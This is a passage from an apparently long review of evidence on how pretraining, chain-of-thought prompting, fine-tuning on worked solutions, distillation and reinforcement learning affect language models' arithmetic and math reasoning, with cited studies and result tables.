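*Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) is one of the few studies that measure what ordinary language contributes when the text contains almost no mathematics. It tests whether a model that has never seen the number zero in arithmetic can work out how to use it, and whether learning a language helps.

They started with OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They turned most numerals into words, so that "100%" became "one hundred percent", and then removed every document that still contained mathematical symbols, which left 45% of the collection. Common dates and times stayed in. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on this text for about 48 billion tokens. An otherwise identical model had no pretraining.

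Both models then learned arithmetic from 10,000 short problems, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. None included the number zero, although the digit 0 could end an answer such as 10. The models learned to solve new problems of the same kind but failed on problems involving zero, such as 3 − 3 or 2 + 6 + 0. Pretraining on language made no difference to these results.

Pretraining did help once Zeng and colleagues added some problems with zero. When 64 of the 10,000 problems contained zero, the pretrained model got more than 60% of the zero problems right. To measure the advantage, they estimated how many examples the model without pretraining would need to reach the same accuracy. On average, pretraining reduced the number of examples needed by 48.5% (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 55.9%).

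Pretraining on billions of tokens of language didn't teach the model to use zero, but it roughly halved the number of examples needed to learn it. The text contained hardly any mathematics, so this gives some support to the idea that a large general corpus helps. The model still needed a few dozen relevant examples to learn to use zero.

A much larger corpus didn't help with zero either. Zeng and colleagues ran the first test on Llama 3.2 1B, which was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens, including plenty of arithmetic. They replaced the digits with new symbols so that the model couldn't use what it had learned about the old ones, and it also failed. But the new symbols make the test rather artificial and a poor guide to how well the model handles ordinary numbers.

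The filtered text still contained number words, so the model could have learned that "three" comes after "two", or even read that two and two make four. The other model had no pretraining, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the advantage came from language specifically. A model pretrained on music or made-up patterns might also have learned arithmetic better than one starting from random parameters.

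## Writing out the steps when answering

A model can learn a method from its pretraining text and still fail to apply it if it has to answer at once. If a prompt ends with "23 × 18 =" and the model may write only the answer, 414, even the first digit depends on the whole calculation. The hundreds digits of the partial products, 230 and 184, add up to 3, and a carry from the tens makes it 4. The model must therefore know the product or work it out before writing anything, and in practice it often guesses.

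If the model may write steps, it can do this instead:

> 23 × 10 = 230
>
> 23 × 8 = 184
>
> 230 + 184 = 414

Each line is an easier problem than the original. By the third line, 230 and 184 are already in the model's own text, so it only has to add them. Writing out the steps takes a couple of dozen tokens instead of one to three.

### Why written steps add computation

Almost all language models are transformers, a type of neural network with a fixed number of layers (GPT-3 has 96). To choose the next token, the model works through its layers in order, and each layer can use information from all the earlier tokens. A longer prompt lets the model do more work in parallel, but not more in sequence. If each step of a long calculation depends on the one before, the model may not have enough layers to finish it.

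Writing a token gets around this limit because the token goes back into the first layer as input. A model that writes *T* tokens before its answer can go through all its layers *T* times, each time starting from what it has already written.

Several groups have proved formal versions of this idea. Feng, Zhang and colleagues studied expressions with brackets and the four basic operations in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023). They worked modulo a prime, keeping only the remainder after division by that prime, so that every number was a single token. Modulo 7, for example, a model could solve (3 + 5) × 4 − 6 by rewriting it as 1 × 4 − 6, then 4 − 6, then 5.

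They proved that for any fixed number of layers, there is a length of expression at which a transformer can't answer every expression directly. This is true even if the width of the layers grows polynomially with the length of the expressions. But a transformer with five layers and a fixed width can solve expressions of any length if it writes out the steps.

The impossibility proof has two main assumptions. The first is that the model's internal numbers have limited precision, with bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length. The second is that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different, which is widely believed but unproven. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, and NC¹ allows the number of layers to grow slowly with the input. A transformer that answers directly can solve only problems in TC⁰, while evaluating these expressions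 is as hard as any problem in NC¹.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how many steps are enough. If *n* is the length of the input and *t*(*n*) is the number of tokens the model may write before answering, their main result is roughly

TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ TIME(*t*(*n*)² + *n*²)

TIME(*x*) is the set of problems that a simple computer can solve in about *x* operations, and CoT(*t*(*n*)) is the set that some transformer can solve by writing *t*(*n*) tokens. So a transformer can carry out any procedure of *t* operations by writing about *t* tokens, but it can't do vastly more with that many tokens.

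Letting a transformer write a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where it would help. If the number of steps is proportional to the input's length, the transformer gains the ability to keep track of something that changes. For example, if someone swaps five cups a thousand times, a model can work out where each one ended up by writing down the new order after every swap. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. The positive results assume a slightly idealized transformer, with simplified attention (the mechanism for drawing on earlier tokens) and a modified normalization step.

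In practice, the numbers inside a model have a fixed precision, often 16 bits. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that under this stricter assumption, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve even fewer problems without writing out steps. With *T* steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit with *T* logic gates can.

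They also trained transformers on four tasks. One was addition modulo a number, which is easy to do in parallel, and a single layer was enough for its simplest form. The other three, which included combining permutations (like the cups) and repeated squaring, seem to require work in sequence. On these, the models needed only a few layers when they wrote out the steps, but needed many layers or failed altogether when they didn't.

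### Limits of the theory

These theorems show what a transformer could do with ideal parameters, which training may not find. But when Feng and colleagues trained transformers on their expressions and three other tasks, the models trained on worked steps learned the tasks and could solve somewhat longer problems than those in their training data. Models trained to answer directly mostly had accuracy below 60%.

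The theorems also concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't give the length at which a particular model, such as GPT-4o, should start to fail. The results depend on the details of the idealized model too. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) notes that early proofs showed transformers with a very restricted kind of attention can't compute parity (whether a list of bits has an odd number of 1s). Parity is the simplest form of modular addition, which Li, Liu and colleagues' one-layer model could do.

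More importantly for arithmetic, the impossibility results apply to long chains of operations and don't rule out answering a single product such as 23 × 18 directly. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) points out that multiplying two numbers is in TC⁰, and *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do it if the layers are wide and precise enough.

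Models that answer directly still fail at long multiplication, so the cause must be at least partly in what they learn. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) concludes that ordinary training doesn't lead a transformer to connect digits that are far apart, although a middle digit of the product depends on many pairs of such digits. In the same study, a model that had learned multiplication through a special training method did have these connections. Writing out the steps probably helps with single products because each step involves fewer digits, so it is easier to learn.

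### The 2022 experiments

Most of this theory came after the discovery that steps help. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues at Google wrote out solutions to eight simple word problems and put them in the prompt before each test question. For comparison, they used a prompt with examples that gave only the answers. Nothing else changed. These are some of their GSM8K results:

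| Model | Parameters (billions) | Answer only (%) | With steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Wei and colleagues concluded that writing out steps helps only models with about 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did slightly worse than when they answered directly. The threshold was only approximate even then, since the 62-billion-parameter PaLM tripled its score by writing out steps. Size also didn't fully explain the gains, because GPT-3 gained 31 points and LaMDA only 8, though the largest versions of the two models were similar in size.

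The gain from writing out steps depended heavily on how many operations a problem needed. On problems with a single operation, the largest PaLM got 94.1% right with or without steps. On MultiArith, whose problems need several operations, writing out steps raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%. This fits the idea that steps help by adding computation in sequence.

Wei and colleagues also tested why the steps helped by giving the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA three other kinds of examples. With a row of dots in place of the steps, the model scored 6.4%, about the same as with direct answers. Dots add tokens, but they carry no intermediate results back to the first layer. The model also had no practice at using dots, so this doesn't prove that blank tokens are useless. With the steps placed after the answer, it scored 6.1%, so the steps weren't helping just by bringing up relevant knowledge. With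 only an equation before the answer, it scored 5.4%, apparently because it had trouble turning a story directly into an equation.

The size threshold no longer holds. Olmo 3 7B is slightly smaller than the smallest PaLM, but its base model solves 75.5% of GSM8K, presumably by writing steps. A few months before the Google paper, Cobbe and colleagues' six-billion-parameter model had already gained from writing steps, after training on worked solutions. So the threshold seems to have applied to models that were prompted to write steps but had seen few worked solutions in training, not to small models in general.

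Models also need less prompting now to write out their steps. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) found in *To CoT or not to CoT?* that asking for steps worked about as well as giving worked examples. They note that ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 write steps for reasoning problems by default.

### Which tasks benefit

Sprague and colleagues collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers to check whether writing out steps helps with almost any kind of reasoning, as many researchers had come to expect after 2022. Steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as following an algorithm, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with steps and 56.1 without.

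Published results may favor methods that work, so they also ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. The pattern was the same. Writing out the steps raised scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K, but almost not at all on common sense or reading comprehension. On MMLU, the multi-subject exam, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

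Sprague and colleagues then split word problems into planning and execution. In one of their examples, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says Courtney overstated the number by 20%. Planning is deciding to divide 48 by 1.2, and execution is calculating the result, 40. They had models write the plan as a short Python program. The models then either gave the answer immediately, worked through the program in steps, or let a computer run it.

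For many models, having the plan accounted for only a small part of the gain. Most of it came from working through the calculation in steps, and in most cases having a computer do the calculation worked even better. This seems to conflict with the LaMDA result, where finding the equation was the hard part. But the newer models were probably better at planning, and a program with several lines, unlike a single equation, also lets a model break a story into parts.

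Based on these findings, CoT could plausibly explain why some models are better at multi-step calculation, but it is a poor explanation for why some are better at reading or comparing numbers. However, Sprague and colleagues tested prompting, not models trained to think at length. They also point out that writing out steps takes more computation than answering directly, so a completely fair test would let the direct method use as much, for instance by combining the answers to several prompts.

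### Single calculations with and without thinking

Word problems require understanding the text as well as calculating. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) tested eight leading models from 2025 on bare calculations, with 500 questions per task and numbers of up to 15 significant digits. They told the models to give only the answer and use no tools, so a model could write out steps only in its separate thinking text, if it had any.

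The researchers ran some models both with as much thinking as possible and with little or none. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers for four of them:

| Model and thinking | Sorting | Addition | Multiplication | Division | Tokens per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 98.4 | 76.6 | 14.2 | 6.6 | 21 |
| GPT-5, maximal | 99.8 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 91.4 | 8,749 |
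| DeepSeek V3.1, none | 99.6 | 74.6 | 20.2 | 16.4 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, maximal | 99.6 | 92.4 | 63.6 | 54.0 | 6,921 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, minimal | 100.0 | 82.2 | 20.6 | 21.8 | 101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, maximal | 99.8 | 91.0 | 42.2 | 48.0 | 11,901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, none | 99.8 | 72.2 | 13.6 | 17.4 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, maximal | 100.0 | 84.0 | 27.8 | 31.6 | 13,698 |

The models were nearly perfect at sorting up to five numbers and at picking the largest or smallest, with or without thinking. Without thinking, they were a little worse at choosing the interval that contains a number, and DeepSeek got 81.4% right. Every model in the study was poor at multiplication and division without thinking. "Addition" here includes subtraction.

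Direct answers were often good estimates, though. Kreitner and colleagues also measured roughly what share of the 15 digits was right before the first error. GPT-5 averaged 30.9% on multiplication with minimal thinking. If we leave out the products it got exactly right, its answers averaged about three correct digits before the first error. A model that answers directly seems to get the size of the product and its first few digits right, but not the rest.

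Thinking before answering fixes much of this but uses many tokens. Kreitner and colleagues, who were arguing for a more efficient way to encode numbers, put the figure at 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single calculation, and GPT-5 averaged about 28,000 on powers and roots. Token use varies more than that range suggests. GPT OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, used only about 1,800 tokens per multiplication and got 87.2% exactly right, while Gemini 2.5 Flash used more than seven times as many and got 27.8%.

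Kreitner and colleagues couldn't check whether the closed models used a calculator, so they treat those models' scores as upper limits. Kimi K2, which had no thinking mode, probably also wrote out steps for some multiplications despite the instructions, since it averaged 78 tokens per multiplication but only 13 per division.

### Gaps between modes and gaps between models

GPT-5 scored 83.6 points higher on multiplication when it was allowed to think. Both scores come from the same model, so training can't be the direct cause of the gap, as with GPT-3.5's two prompts in the 2023 study. But training may explain why GPT-5 gained so much from thinking.

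Writing out steps can explain a gap between two models only if one writes them and the other doesn't, or if one writes better steps. Suppose a benchmark lists GPT-5 with maximal thinking at 97.8% and DeepSeek V3.1 without thinking at 20.2%. Letting DeepSeek think too closes 43.4 points of the 77.6-point gap. The remaining 34.2 points need another explanation, such as better training in how to use the steps. When neither model thinks at length, GPT-5 scores 6 points lower than DeepSeek, so the ranking also depends on how much the models think.

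Even when both models are allowed to write steps, one may do so by default while the other answers immediately. A comparison should therefore report whether each model wrote steps, visible or hidden, and how many tokens it used. If CoT training mainly taught model A to write steps by default, its lead over B could shrink or vanish once B is prompted to write them too. If A still leads when both write steps, that default alone can't explain its lead.

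## Fine-tuning on instructions and worked solutions

Premise 4 is that training on worked solutions improves numerical reasoning itself, rather than just making a model write steps by default. To test it, researchers need to rule out that other fine-tuning, such as training on the same problems without the steps, would have worked just as well.

### What the model learns to predict

Fine-tuning uses almost the same loss as pretraining, except that only the response counts. Ali and Hossain (2026), in *MathShikkha*, use a loss that for one example is

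*L* = −(*m*₁ ln *p*₁ + … + *m*_T ln *p*_T)

The token probabilities *p*ₜ are the same as in pretraining, and the mask *m*ₜ is 0 for tokens in the problem and 1 for tokens in the response.

If the response to Beth's cookie problem is just "6", the loss has a single term, and the model can lower it only by getting from the problem to 6 in one pass through its layers. If the response is the full worked solution, the loss has several dozen terms, nearly all of them from the steps. The model then predicts the final 6 with "96 ÷ 16 =" already in its context.

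The fine-tuning loss gives numbers no special weight. A 96 in the middle of a worked solution counts about as much as the word "dozen", so the model learns how people lay out a solution as well as any arithmetic in it.

A model trained on bare answers also tends to give bare answers when tested, which makes even a carefully matched comparison hard to interpret.

### Instruction tuning with and without steps

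Chung et al. ran an experiment of this kind with Flan, the instruction-tuning mixture behind FlanT5. Only nine of Flan's many datasets contained worked steps. Chung et al. fine-tuned PaLM models on those nine, on the rest, or on all of them, then tested the models on benchmarks kept out of training.

When required to write steps, models tuned without the nine datasets did substantially worse than untuned PaLM. Adding the nine datasets raised their performance above untuned PaLM's and didn't harm direct answers. So instruction tuning alone doesn't explain better reasoning, and without worked examples it can make a model worse at using steps.

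The ablation reports averages over benchmarks that are mostly not about numbers, so it doesn't show how much of the effect concerned arithmetic. The finished models' scores on math problems are more informative. On MGSM, a set of GSM8K problems translated into other languages, fine-tuning improved the largest PaLM much more when it wrote out steps (from 45.9% to 57.0%) than when it answered directly (from 18.3% to 21.2%). Flan-PaLM also reached 83.9% on GSM8K by taking a majority vote over many sampled solutions, but the Flan mixture included GSM8K's training problems.

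The largest FlanT5 stayed below 10% on the multilingual benchmark MGSM. T5 had learned mostly from English text, so this is a poor test of its arithmetic, but it does show that the same worked examples can help one model much less than another.

### The same problems with and without steps

Cobbe and colleagues had already compared training with and without steps on the same GSM8K problems. Ali and Hossain ran a more thorough test of this kind in Bangla. GPT-5.4 wrote solutions to a collection of problems, and they fine-tuned four small models on 1,030 of them, once with the solutions and once with only the answers. They then tested the models on 291 other problems from the same collection and on about 430 problems from school textbooks:

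| Model | Same collection, answers only (%) | Same collection, with steps (%) | Textbooks, untuned (%) | Textbooks, answers only (%) | Textbooks, with steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 49.5 | 47.4 | 68.8 | 46.5 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 47.1 | 44.0 | 58.6 | 37.7 | 65.8 |
| Mathstral 7B | 48.8 | 43.6 | 25.7 | 26.2 | 49.8 |
| GanitLLM 4B | 29.6 | 48.1 | 67.2 | 45.1 | 72.1 |

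On the same collection, training with the steps helped only GanitLLM. The other three models did slightly worse with them, but not significantly. When Ali and Hossain repeated the Qwen experiment with a different random seed, the model trained on answers alone scored 11 points higher than the one trained with the steps.

On the textbook problems, every model scored 20 to 28 points higher after training with steps than after answer-only training. This gap supports Premise 4 less strongly than its size suggests, because for Qwen, DeepSeek and GanitLLM, most or all of it came from answer-only training lowering their scores. Compared with its untuned version, Qwen lost 22 points from answer-only training and 2 points from training with steps. DeepSeek and GanitLLM gained 5 to 7 points from training with steps, and only Mathstral gained a lot.

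These models had already been trained for mathematics, at least some of them on worked solutions. Answer-only training probably taught them to stop writing steps, since they used about 7 to 26 tokens per problem afterwards, compared with more than 370 for the versions trained with steps. On the textbook problems, the answer-only Qwen solved 56.6% of one-step problems and 25.7% of three-step problems. The version trained with steps fell less, from 72.4% to 62.4%. A useful further test would be to make the answer-only models write steps and see how much of the gap remains.

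Ali and Hossain also had people grade the models' reasoning on problems from the original collection. Training did not make the steps more valid. The clearest change was that the trained models wrote in Bangla, while the untuned models had almost always used English. In about 15% of the graded responses, the model reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning.

### Wrong and scrambled steps

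Another way to find out what models learn from worked solutions is to damage the solutions before training. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the researchers started with 4,618 long traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, all with correct answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these traces and on damaged versions of them. These are the averages over four tests of mostly competition-level mathematics:

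| Training data | Average (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

The model kept more than half of the gain when 70% of the digits in the traces were replaced. Those traces must have been full of false calculations, so the model can't have learned much correct arithmetic from them. When the steps were shuffled, the whole gain disappeared, although every step was still on the right topic. The model trained on shuffled traces often began its answer with "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider.

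Small differences in the table mean little because one of the four tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems but counts for a quarter of the average. Three AIME problems account for 2.5 points of the 3.2-point gap between the correct traces and the ones with wrong answers.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, ran a larger test of training on incorrect solutions. They had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 problems 16 times each, which produced 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 incorrect ones. They then trained several Qwen and Llama models on one set or the other. On average, the incorrect solutions produced 94.7% of the gain in mathematics that the correct ones did.

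The 4-billion-parameter base model solved 13.1% of the training problems before fine-tuning, 34.6% after training only on failed attempts at such problems, and 36.4% after training on correct solutions. If the models had mainly been memorizing facts, they should have repeated the mistakes in the failed attempts, but they didn't. This doesn't mean that nonsense is good training data, because a solution with the wrong answer may contain only one mistake.

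In another experiment, Yu and colleagues trained models only on problems that the base model already solved at least seven times out of eight. There were 444 such problems for one model and 643 for another, with many sampled solutions to each. The gains on other tests were close to those from training on 3,000 random problems. Yu and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mostly teaches a model to organize what it already knows into long, structured reasoning.

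That seems right for models that already know the mathematics. It means the steps matter mainly as examples of how to work through a problem, and less for their extra mathematical content. These experiments don't test whether the same holds for a model that doesn't yet know how to divide.

Some other evidence suggests that the order of an explanation matters less. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) cites work by Wadhwa and colleagues in which training on explanations still helped when the researchers shuffled them or put them after the answer. An explanation after the answer can't add computation before it, so the benefit must have come from training itself. But the gains may not have involved calculation, and the explanations may have been much shorter than the traces Li and colleagues shuffled.

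Worked solutions can also make a model worse. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on short conventional solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection, and its MATH-500 score fell from 84.8% to 70.4%. Fine-tuning on the long traces instead had raised it to 89.2%. Both versions had "CoT training", so a yes-or-no answer to Premise 5 would miss the difference of almost 19 points between them.

### Learning from a stronger model

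Most of the recent CoT training data comes from other models. Training a smaller or weaker model on the output of a stronger one is called distillation. One early argument for it was the number of examples needed. Cobbe and colleagues had estimated that even a 175-billion-parameter model would need at least a hundred times more training problems to reach 80% on GSM8K.

In *TinyGSM*, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a problem from GSM8K's training set, or a version with irrelevant details added, and asked for ten similar problems with solutions. Repeating this cost about $3,600 and produced 12.3 million problems, more than 1,600 times as many as in GSM8K's training set.

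The solutions are short Python programs. In one problem, Sarah buys 10 trays of food at $50 each and 8 cases of drinks at $20 each. The program stores the four numbers, calculates the two totals and adds them. A computer runs the program, so the model has to set up the multiplication but doesn't have to calculate 8 × 20. Liu and colleagues removed programs that wouldn't run but had no reference answers to check the rest against.

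Fine-tuning on this data raised Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, from 44.6% to 68.2% on GSM8K. A model with only 125 million parameters reached 63.1%. Liu and colleagues raised Phi-1.5's score to 81.5% by adding a separate checking model, also with 1.3 billion parameters. Phi-1.5 wrote 48 programs for each problem, the checker scored them, and the highest-scoring one counted as the answer.

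The checker therefore supplied 13.3 of the 36.9 points gained. It was also the reason the small models beat GPT-3.5, which scored 77.4%. The checker was trained on attempts at GSM8K's own training problems, labeled using the known answers, and this gave it information that GPT-3.5's solutions didn't contain. The checker's size mattered more than the size of the model writing the programs. A 125-million-parameter model with a 1.3-billion-parameter checker scored 76.1%, while a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a 125-million-parameter checker scored 71.7%.

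TinyGSM shows that a very small model can learn to set up grade-school problems if it sees enough worked examples. It is weaker evidence about numerical reasoning in general, because Python did the arithmetic, the training problems imitated the GSM8K test, and Liu and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on the answers alone. The model still scored 75.6% on SVAMP, another set of word problems, so what it learned wasn't limited to GSM8K.

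Liu and colleagues also list scores for models that other groups built on Llama 2. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 solved 14.6% of GSM8K. MetaMath, the same model fine-tuned on questions derived from GSM8K and MATH, solved 66.5%, ahead of the untuned Llama 2 70B at 56.8%. MetaMath wrote its solutions in words, without using Python. The two 7-billion-parameter models had the same pretraining, so fine-tuning must explain the 52-point gap, not the corpus, though practice on such similar problems probably accounts for a lot of it.

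### Small and large sets of solutions

By 2025, some researchers thought that a few hundred examples might be enough. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, started with tens of millions of problems and kept 817 that strong models often failed. They then picked detailed solutions that checked their own work. These are some of their results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct after training on different sets:

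| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 (%) | Grade-school problems (%) | Average of ten tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5 | 56.7 | 49.9 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 76.2 | 72.8 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2 | 39.0 | 58.3 |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5 | 36.2 | 32.3 |

A gain in contest mathematics doesn't guarantee a gain in simple word problems. The large OpenThoughts set tripled the AIME score but lowered the score on grade-school problems by almost 18 points. In a similar result from Li and colleagues, 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 raised Qwen's AIME score by 40 points but lowered its MGSM score from 42.3% to 33.7%. Both grade-school tests use languages other than English, which may partly explain the drops.

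Preparing the 817 examples also took a lot of work. Ye and colleagues needed strong reasoning models to find the problems and write many of the solutions, and they studied the solutions themselves to decide what made a good one. Selection also mattered in *s1* (2025), which narrowed 59,000 examples down to 1,000. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that training on the chosen 1,000 gave a score of 50.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 53.3% for all 59,000 and 36.7% for a random 1,000. Training on the full set took 394 GPU hours instead of 7. The difference between 50.0% and 53.3% is a single problem, so the test could easily have missed a real advantage for the larger set.

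The evidence for large fine-tuning sets comes mostly from smaller models. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than a thousand experiments on how to build such a set, most of them with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Scores rose as the set grew from 316 examples to 31,600. Training on the final set of 1.2 million examples, 850,000 of them in mathematics, raised the model's score from 8.0% to 53.3% on AIME 2025, a contest held after Qwen2.5 came out. The final set also did better than the LIMO and s1 sets on the same model.

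Li and colleagues raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen from 16.7% to 56.7% on AIME 2024 by training it on Bespoke-Stratos, a public set of 17,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces. Guha and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same set scored 14.3%, about the same as the untuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 15.0%. The test setups differed, but the contrast is large. A small model seems to need far more examples than a large one to improve this way.

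More data can also mean more problems or more solutions to each problem, and more solutions seem to work about as well as more problems. Yu and colleagues sampled about 64,000 solutions in each case and then removed the wrong ones. Performance was almost the same whether the solutions came from 500 problems or 16,000. Guha and colleagues likewise found that performance suffered little when they generated 16 solutions per question instead of collecting new questions.

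They also tried removing bad answers, but it didn't help. In mathematics, fine-tuning on solutions that had passed a check by a GPT model gave an average of 61.4%, compared with 64.8% for an equally large random selection. This agrees with the experiments on wrong answers.

### Whether small sets need a strong base

LIMO and s1 both fine-tuned Qwen2.5, which had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics. LIMO's 817 examples may have shown the model how to use skills it already had. If so, the results are weak evidence about how a model acquires those skills.

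Ye and colleagues largely agree. They hypothesize that a few examples are enough only if pretraining has already supplied the knowledge. To test this, they trained an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It has the same architecture and number of parameters as Qwen2.5, but its pretraining data was weaker, especially in mathematics and code. It scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH-500, compared with 57.1% and 94.8% for Qwen2.5.

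The two models may also differ in the amount of pretraining text and in their earlier instruction tuning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of mathematics in the corpus. Still, the 817 examples seem unlikely to account for the 47-point gap.

Results for other models are mixed. Li and colleagues found that seven of eight models improved noticeably after fine-tuning on 17,000 traces, but Llama 3.1 8B gained only a little on a set of olympiad problems. It had also scored poorly on those problems when any success in eight attempts counted, which suggests that it could rarely produce a correct solution. Yu and colleagues got clearer gains by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on more than 20,000 shorter solutions, which raised its average score on general knowledge, science and coding tests from 25.7% to 32.2%.

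The objection limits how far the small-set results generalize, but it doesn't show that something else caused them. The same Qwen2.5 model scored 40 points higher on AIME after fine-tuning on the 817 examples, so the worked solutions did improve its performance. How much they improve another model depends on what that model already knows, and a weaker or smaller one may need many more of them.

Before the LIMO training, Qwen2.5 scored 16.5% on AIME 2024, so it could have led Qwen1.5 by at most 16.5 points. Afterwards it led by 47.1 points. Training both models on the same CoT examples therefore widened the gap by at least 30 points. If A and B are like these two models, Premise 5 is false, because B had the CoT training too. But A's lead would be much smaller without that training, and its size depends on how the training combined with what each model had learned before.

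## Reinforcement learning and what it needs from pretraining

Worked solutions can show a model a method that it wouldn't have found on its own. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can't do this, because the model has to write every solution itself. The possible gains from reinforcement learning therefore depend even more on what the model learned earlier.

### Why a model that never succeeds learns nothing

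In each round of training, the model draws each token at random from the probabilities it assigns, so the solutions in a group differ. An update then makes solutions with a positive advantage (a reward above the group's average) more probable and the others less probable.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show what happens when every solution is wrong. In the common version they use, the advantage also takes the spread of the rewards into account:

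*Â*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / (σ + ε)

Here *r̄* is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The update is proportional to

*Â*₁∇ln π(*y*₁) + … + *Â*_G ∇ln π(*y*_G)

where π(*y*ᵢ) is the model's probability of writing solution *y*ᵢ, and ∇ln π(*y*ᵢ) is the change in the parameters that would raise it fastest. If all the rewards are 0, then *r̄* is 0, every advantage is 0, and so is the whole sum.

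A model that almost never succeeds is hardly better off. If each attempt has probability *p* of being correct, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one correct solution is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸, which is 57% when *p* is 10% but only 0.8% when *p* is 0.1%.

### Pass@k

The same formula gives a standard measure of what a model can do in several attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct:

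pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a pass@16 of 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. To score a whole benchmark, researchers average pass@k over its problems.

Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test has two problems and a model solves each on 10% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@256 is practically 100%. After training, it always solves the first problem and never solves the second. Both measures are now 50%, so the model is much better on a single attempt but can solve only half as many problems.

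Benchmarks usually report something close to pass@1. Pass@256 has little practical use unless someone can tell which of the 256 answers is right, but it roughly shows which problems a model can solve at all.

### New ability or more reliable answers

Researchers agree that reinforcement learning raises pass@1. They disagree about whether it lets a model solve problems that it couldn't solve before.

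Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case that it doesn't. They compared open base models (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters) with versions trained with reinforcement learning, mostly on the training problems of GSM8K and MATH. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then passed them on every mathematics benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

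The results for individual problems showed the same pattern. Reinforcement learning increased both the number of problems the model nearly always solved and the number it never solved. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved many more problems than its base model, however many attempts they were given. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already write, while distillation can add new ones.

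Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found much the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH. These are some of their scores with a standard method, in percent:

| Attempts | MATH-500, base | MATH-500, trained | AIME 2025, base | AIME 2025, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5 | 77.5 | 7.4 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 83.8 | 84.6 | 16.0 | 19.1 |
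| 16 | 90.8 | 88.3 | 26.4 | 26.3 |
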